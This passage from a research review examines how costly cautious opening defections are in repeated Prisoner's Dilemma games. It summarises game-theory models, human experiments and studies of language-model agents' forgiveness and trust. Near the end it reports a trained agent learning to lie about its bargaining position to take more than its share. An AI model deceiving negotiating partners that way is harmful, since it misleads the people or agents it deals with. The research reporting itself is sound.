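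Starting over can also bring other losses. Ghosh and Ray mention unemployment between jobs and costly gifts at the start of a relationship. In the running example, a player who must sit out one round and earns nothing in it loses 3/4, three times the temptation. New partners could then cooperate immediately, although a player who loses a partner through no fault of its own still loses the 3/4.

### Can some players cooperate immediately?

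Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara assume that all players are alike and can only cooperate fully or defect. Under these assumptions, a plan that everyone follows must begin with defection, but a population with a mix of plans can sometimes do better. In one of their examples, the payoffs are T = 60, R = 55, P = 0 and S = −1, and each player survives to the next round with probability 0.95. Some players cooperate immediately, while others defect once and then cooperate. If two players with different plans meet, the late cooperator exploits the early one and they separate.

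When everyone defects once, players average 49.6 per round, about 10% less than R. In the stable mixture, nearly nine in ten cooperate immediately and everyone averages about 54. The early cooperators can be exploited, but they usually find each other quickly and then stay together. A player who cheats and leaves risks meeting a late cooperator next.

This works only if the temptation is small enough. With the running example's payoffs and partnerships of about 100 rounds, the same formulas give late cooperators a higher average payoff in any mixture of the two, so early cooperators would disappear.

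A little information about the past may also help. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* finds that hazing is shorter when players who have reached the cooperative phase can give their partner a letter to show to their next partner, even though nobody can verify what the letter says.

### Unequal partners and unequal hazing

In *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) drop the requirement that both players do the same thing in every round. In one of their games, two players who always cooperate each earn 8 per round. If they instead take turns defecting while the other cooperates, each alternates between earning 17 and 0, an average of 8.5. Taking turns wouldn't help in the running example, where it averages only 1/2.

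The hazing that loses the players the least in total may also be unfair. In another game, both players earn 99 by cooperating and could get 100 by cheating. One round in which they earn 5 and 50 is enough to deter both. Compared with cooperating, they lose 94 and 49, or 143 in total, whereas they would lose 198 in an equal round where both earn nothing. The first player loses almost twice as much as the second, although both face the same temptation.

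When payoffs are unequal, players may also leave without cheating. If a plan pays one player 1 in the first round and nothing in the second, that player can leave after the first round and collect another 1 with a new partner. Fleischmann and colleagues therefore require that no player can gain by cheating or by leaving early.

### Do populations find the cheapest hazing period?

A stable plan is of little use if players never arrive at it. Russell and colleagues study populations in which more successful plans spread, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. Each plan lists m actions, and players repeat the last one forever. For m = 3 and very patient players, their formula implies that a third of all possible starting mixtures end in permanent defection. For m = 7 the share is at most one in eleven, and it approaches zero as plans get longer. (If partnerships can also end by chance, this upper limit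 no longer falls to zero.)

But these populations often haze longer than they need to. At m = 7 there are 17 stable plans, one of which is to defect forever. The best plan defects twice and then always cooperates. In simulations from 100,000 random starting mixtures, the plans that most often took over had longer hazing periods. Russell and colleagues explain that many competing plans exploit the best plan by defecting at some point where it cooperates.

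Extra opening defections matter most in short partnerships. Increasing them from two to six raises the lost share from 1.3% to 3.9% when partnerships average 100 rounds, and from 13% to 31% when they average ten.

In the model just described, partners automatically start over whenever their actions differ. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, instead let 20 learning agents decide when to leave. The agents used the same payoffs and had no information about new partners. Each learned one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds. Most learned to defect in the first round and then stay. After that they mostly cooperated, either unconditionally or by playing tit-for-tat, and many left partners who defected. Mutual cooperation levelled off at about 75% of outcomes. Agents who were instead matched at random quickly learned to defect.

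Frequent changes of partner probably explain much of the missing 25%. About a quarter of the agents switched partners at each opportunity, so about a quarter of all rounds were first meetings, in which most agents defected. The average partnership therefore lasted only four rounds. At that length, agents lose about 17% of the attainable reward to one hazing round, by the formula above.

In theory, one round of hazing shouldn't be enough to make agents stay with these payoffs, but only because leaving and staying would give equal payoffs. These agents also had another reason to stay: an agent that left a cooperative partner might next meet one that kept defecting after the first round. Russell and colleagues similarly argue that leaving has greater consequences in a varied population than repeating the opening.

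Agents did worse when they could also learn a separate policy for the second round. Most defected in both of the first two rounds, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes of training.

An agent that joins such a population can't shorten the hazing by cooperating immediately. Some of the learned policies stay with a partner who defects in the first round and leave one who cooperates, because a cooperator might retaliate later and the next partner might be another easy target. An agent that cooperates in the first round can therefore lose both that round's payoff and the partner.

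## Do people and language models let a cautious start be repaired?

A cautious start loses a negligible share of the payoff in a long game only if the partner forgives it within a bounded time. In experiments, many people forgive two opening defections after a few cooperative moves, but a sizeable minority apparently do not, at least within 30 rounds. Language models range from forgiving immediately to hardly forgiving at all, but few experiments have measured this directly.

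### Why a high cooperation rate isn't enough

The three partners below all cooperate in every round with a copy of themselves. They differ only in how they play after either player defects. The losses are for the Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example (R = 3/4, P = 1/4, S = 0, T = 1). The agent defects once and then cooperates, except against grim trigger, where it keeps defecting.

| Partner | Cooperation with a copy | Reply to one opening defection | Agent's loss over 100 rounds |
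|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 100% | Keeps cooperating | −0.25 (a gain) |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | Defects once | 0.5 |
| Grim trigger | 100% | Defects forever | 49.25 |

To tell these partners apart, an experimenter has to introduce a defection and record what follows. An average cooperation rate doesn't provide that information.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average can be misleading. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B in a ten-round game in which six players pay into a shared pool. If the pool misses a target, all the players may lose their savings. When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive level of risk, which looks like well-judged cooperation. The researchers then seated each model with five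 scripted partners who never paid. This put the target out of reach, so every payment was wasted, yet every model still paid something.

An agent would lose nothing by defecting at the start against a partner that ignores what others do. But anyone could exploit such a partner, and it would be overlooking the defection rather than forgiving it.

### People after two opening defections

*Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that closely resembles a cautious start. In it, 138 students played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a computer program that they believed was another person. Depending on the condition, the program defected in rounds 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12, or it never defected. After its two defections it cooperated 30 times in a row, whatever the student did. The students did not learn that the game was about to end until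 ten rounds remained. A second experiment, with 108 students, added questions about their feelings and their opinion of the partner.

| Program's defections | Students' cooperation in the last ten rounds, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| None | 88% | 83% |

Two defections at the start lowered cooperation by about 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted more than 20 rounds. The same two defections after ten friendly rounds made no significant difference.

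Cooperation reached a stable and fairly high level after about five cooperative moves by the program, sometimes fewer. If everyone recovered fully at that speed, with k = 2 opening defections and f = 5 rounds of retaliation, the lost share would be 5.3% in a game of 100 rounds and 0.053% in a game of 10,000.

But the averages probably combine people who forgave completely with people who didn't forgive at all. In experiment 1, the students who met an immediate betrayal had an average cooperation rate of 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 0.46, which would occur if every student either always cooperated or never did. In experiment 2, the standard deviation was 0.45, and the largest possible was 0.49. Most students must therefore have cooperated either almost always or almost never. This fits the popularity of grim trigger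 in laboratory games.

If a minority never forgives, the share of reward lost to a cautious start stays above some minimum however long the game lasts. Suppose the gap in the last ten rounds lasted forever and each person either always or never cooperated. In the running example, an agent that kept cooperating with everyone would lose 22% of its reward using the figures from experiment 1 and 27% using those from experiment 2. If it went back to defecting against the people who never returned to cooperation, it would lose about 14% or 17%, respectively. Over 100 rounds that is roughly ten units of payoff, while two opening defections save at most half a unit against a constant defector.

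Thirty rounds are too few to show whether the holdouts would have come back eventually. In experiment 2, students' opinions of a partner who had betrayed them right away improved over time, and their anger faded. But after 20 cooperative rounds they rated this partner at 4.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.37 for a partner who had never defected. The first impression also accounted statistically for the later difference in cooperation, whereas anger did not. If opinions had kept improving and the gap had closed after a few hundred rounds, the lost share would again shrink toward zero in longer games.

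### Does it depend on what people expect?

Before the first round, the students in these experiments read a short text on the benefits of cooperation, and Lount and colleagues chose the payoffs and instructions to encourage it. An opening defection therefore broke an expectation that the experimenters had helped to create.

*When Trust Backfires* describes experiments that primed some people to feel high trust and others low trust before a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared players in the United States and Japan. People with low initial trust were more likely to keep cooperating after an early defection, and they reacted with less distrust and bad feeling. A cautious start may therefore do less damage among people who are used to hedging, such as those in a market where every new partnership begins with a few poor rounds.

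Earlier research also suggests that later betrayals aren't always safer. In an experiment by Bottom and colleagues (2002), reviewed by Lount and colleagues, a betrayal after 15 friendly rounds provoked stronger emotions and reduced cooperation more than one after five. The experiment didn't include a first-round betrayal. The damage may be greatest at the very start, fall once the partners have some shared history, and rise again when they have come to rely on each other. A comment by Oliver Schilke, who studied breaches of trust in an investment game, points against that later rise. He told Medical News Today that people may be more forgiving when they have known each other for a while than when they have just met.

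An apology may not be enough after a bad start. According to Lount and colleagues, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, were surprised to find that an apology was not enough to restore trust. Other studies had found apologies very effective. Lount and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference, because Schweitzer and colleagues placed the breach of trust at the very beginning.

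The reason for a breach may also affect how well an apology restores trust. *Promises and Lies* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2004) in which people judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but less when the accusation was dishonesty. An apology for an opening defection may therefore restore little trust if the partner sees the defection as deliberate exploitation.

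People can also protect themselves without defecting outright, by playing for low stakes first, but the two-round experiments described earlier gave mixed results.

### How language models respond to a betrayal

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether language models forgive. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept defecting for the rest of the game after its partner defected once. An agent that defects even once against such a partner, or against grim trigger, loses about two thirds of the attainable reward. Fontana and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found that other early models retaliated less and forgave more than people do, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CoopEval*.

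*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports how often language-model agents returned to cooperation after both players had defected, in games where noise sometimes changed a player's move. One type of agent did so 9% of the time without communication (confidence interval 5% to 14%) and 22% of the time when agents could exchange messages (18% to 27%). The agents resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat when silent and forgiving ones when they could talk. The paper attributes the increase to honest messages, which help a partner recognise an accidental defection as a mistake.

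We can estimate the lost share from these rates if we assume that the agent defects once and then keeps cooperating, and that the partner returns to cooperating with the same probability in each round.

| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the partner returns, per round | 9% | 22% |
| Average wait | 11 rounds | 4.5 rounds |
| Lost share, 100 rounds | 11% | 4.2% |
| Lost share, 10,000 rounds | 0.11% | 0.042% |
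| Chance that the partner returns within three rounds | 25% | 53% |

The real losses may be smaller, because the measured rates apply after *mutual* defection, and a partner that has just seen the agent cooperate would probably return to cooperation sooner. The last row matters to a perfectly safe agent, which can make only three unanswered acts of cooperation after a single gift of 3/4. Being able to send messages could roughly double such an agent's chance of a successful repair.

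Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, staged a betrayal and a costly apology in a ten-round game between agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent ran a firm and chose how much to produce. Each firm earns most from cooperation when both produce 3.75 units, but either can gain in the short run by producing more. Once the firms were cooperating, the researchers raised one firm's output to 5.625 in round 6, and the other agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, they cut that firm's output to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

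By the game's profit formula, the apology reduced the offender's profit that round by 6.25, or 22% of what it would have earned by cooperating. The offender could have gained at most 3.5 from the original betrayal. If partners generally forgave on these terms, a cautious start would lose almost nothing in a long game. However, Yao and colleagues show only one run, so we can't tell how often the repair works. Their instructions may also have influenced the outcome. In a sample prompt from their other game, they tell the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits it.

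### Apologies that transfer payoff

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) ran a larger-scale test on newer models: GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told pairs of identical models how the previous round had supposedly gone, let each model decide whether to apologise, and recorded whether it cooperated in the next round. In one experiment, a model that apologised could also offer to take on part of the other's penalty.

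When copies of the same model played each other and one had defected, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral. The models' apologies did not reliably match their behaviour. Claude apologised even after mutual cooperation, and Mistral apologised after being the victim of a defection, then kept defecting even when its partner cooperated.

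The running example shows why it matters whether an apology includes payment. Suppose the agent defects in round 1 while its partner cooperates, and both cooperate from round 2 on unless the partner retaliates first.

| After the opening defection | Agent's loss | Partner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Partner retaliates once, as tit-for-tat does | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent apologises and pays 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
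| Agent apologises and pays 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent apologises and pays nothing | −1/4 (a gain) | 3/4 |

A partner that accepts free apologies rewards the agent for defecting. Full compensation removes the partner's loss, and the agent loses no more from it than from one round of retaliation. A perfectly safe agent can give the partner at most 1/2, because it needs to keep 1/4 of its gift to cover the risk of cooperating in round 2.

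The result for GPT-5.5 and Gemini suggests that some models would accept such a repair immediately. But the researchers had scripted the earlier round, the experiment ended after one further move, and the compensation didn't count toward any final score. The study therefore measures the first step of a recovery and can't show whether cooperation would last.

### Suspicion that outlasts the failure

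A partner may resume cooperating and still trust the agent less. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied this with a game in which four agents had to combine the answers to four puzzles to escape from a room. To measure trust, Chen let agents spend a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, or save the coin and risk acting on a wrong answer. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a script whose reliability Chen controlled.

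The table shows the average number of checks per game when the agents had no memory of earlier games, when the scripted teammate had always been right, and when it had failed in the first game and then been right in the next ten. The last column shows the share of the normal reduction in checking that still occurred after the teammate's early failure.

| Model | No memory | Always reliable | One early failure | Share of trust regained |
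|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | None |

Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, formed little or no trust in the first place. Each condition with memory had only five to ten runs, so small differences between models mean little, but the contrast between Sonnet and Gemini is large.

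Failures also drew more checking when they came close together. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate's puzzle, compared with 24% after two failures far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53% and 37%. A cautious start puts all its defections at the beginning, so it may look more like a settled habit than the same number of scattered mistakes would.

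However, wrong answers are failures of competence, and a model might judge a deliberate defection differently. Extra checking is also a milder response than defection. If a partner kept cooperating but deducted 0.01 per round from the agent's reward to cover extra checks, that reward would fall by 1.3% in the running example for as long as the checking lasted.

### Longer memory can mean longer grudges

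Language models can reread the exact record of earlier rounds, and a longer record may keep old defections visible to them. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in four repeated games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds each model could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

The Prisoner's Dilemma was the mildest case. These are average cooperation rates between copies of the same model:

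| Rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 93.6% | 99.9–100% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 94.3% | 100% |
| 80 | 20.6% | 85.3% | 100% |

At the running example's payoffs, two copies of GPT-OSS-20B would lose about 5% of the attainable reward when shown two rounds and 53% when shown 80. The five other models (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-4-Scout-17B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) had near-perfect scores, but these are almost no evidence of forgiveness because the models hardly ever faced a defection.

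Another experiment comes closer to testing forgiveness. It used the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. The researchers showed models an 80-round history but replaced 78 of the rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. The prompt was as long as before, so the models must have been reacting to the defections in the record rather than to its length.

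Suppose a partner retaliates for as long as it can see any of the agent's opening defections. With an 80-round window and ten opening defections, the lost share is 8.6% in a 1,000-round game and 0.86% in a 10,000-round game. The loss could be much larger if the partner's retaliation provokes more retaliation, because new defections would then enter the record as fast as old ones leave it. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of cycle, in which one stray defection triggers a defensive response that stays in the history and makes further defections more likely.

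Asking a model to reason in writing often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it in the game where reasoning affected it most. What the model reasons about also seems to matter. After Mistral-7B was trained on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game, its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 80 visible rounds rose from 85% to 100%. The increase may reflect greater forgiveness, but a model that had learned to cooperate unconditionally would score the same.

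### Does the lost share shrink when models play longer?

If models lost payoff only through cautious openings, their average payoff per round should approach the full-cooperation payoff as games get longer. Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in every possible pairing. The last column below shows what the shortfall per round would be in longer games if the models lost the same total amount as in the shortest games.

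| Average length | Average payoff per round | Shortfall from 2 | Shortfall if the loss per game were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 rounds | 1.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 rounds | 1.77 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 10 rounds | 1.84 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The shortfall did not shrink as a fixed loss would. In the longest games it was still about 8% of the attainable reward, more than three times the predicted value, so something kept reducing payoffs after the opening. It could have been retaliation, but some models also defected for other reasons. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes chose its moves at random to "stay unpredictable". These games were also very short, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in 1,000 rounds.

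Opening defections were most common in the two games where models cooperated least successfully, the repeated Public Goods Game and Traveler's Dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of these games. Players captured only about a third of the possible gain from cooperation in them, compared with 77% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 89% in the Trust Game. The early defections may have been hard to repair, but these two games are also more complicated, so models may have played them badly throughout.

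Early defection can also affect how an agent's next partner treats it. When models changed partners every round and could see each other's recent records, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. In that setting, an agent may have to repair its reputation with people or models it never defected against.

Selection could reduce the shortfall. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. In the five-round version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff rose from 1.77 to 1.98, so the shortfall almost disappeared. But the models that spread were those that did well with each other, and they would not necessarily forgive a newcomer that starts by defecting.

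### Can training produce a forgiving partner?

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce defectors. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models to maximize their own reward in social dilemmas, and all of them drifted toward selfish play. A cautious start loses nothing with a partner like that, because the partner would not have cooperated anyway.

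They then used Advantage Alignment, a method that also accounts for how an agent's actions affect what its opponent learns to do. Trained this way, Qwen-2.5-7B cooperated with copies of itself and with constant cooperators, and it defected against constant defectors after losing the first round to them. In a sample Prisoner's Dilemma, it punished a defection once and returned to cooperation when its partner did. In a sample negotiation game, it punished for two rounds before cooperating again. These two games are individual examples, so they don't show how often cooperation recovers.

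If the model reliably punished only once, an agent could repair a cautious start as quickly as with tit-for-tat. The Prisoner's Dilemma in these experiments lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. One opening defection would lose the agent 1 of the 30 points it could earn from mutual cooperation, or 3.3%, and three opening defections would lose it 5 points, or 17%.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible from a fixed opponent in a bargaining game with messages. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the new agent learned to lie about its position and take more than its share. Against the model trained with Advantage Alignment, it learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned the most. A partner can therefore be willing to forgive without being easy to exploit. However, the training isn't dependable yet, since two of eight runs in the bargaining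 game produced an agent that always defected.
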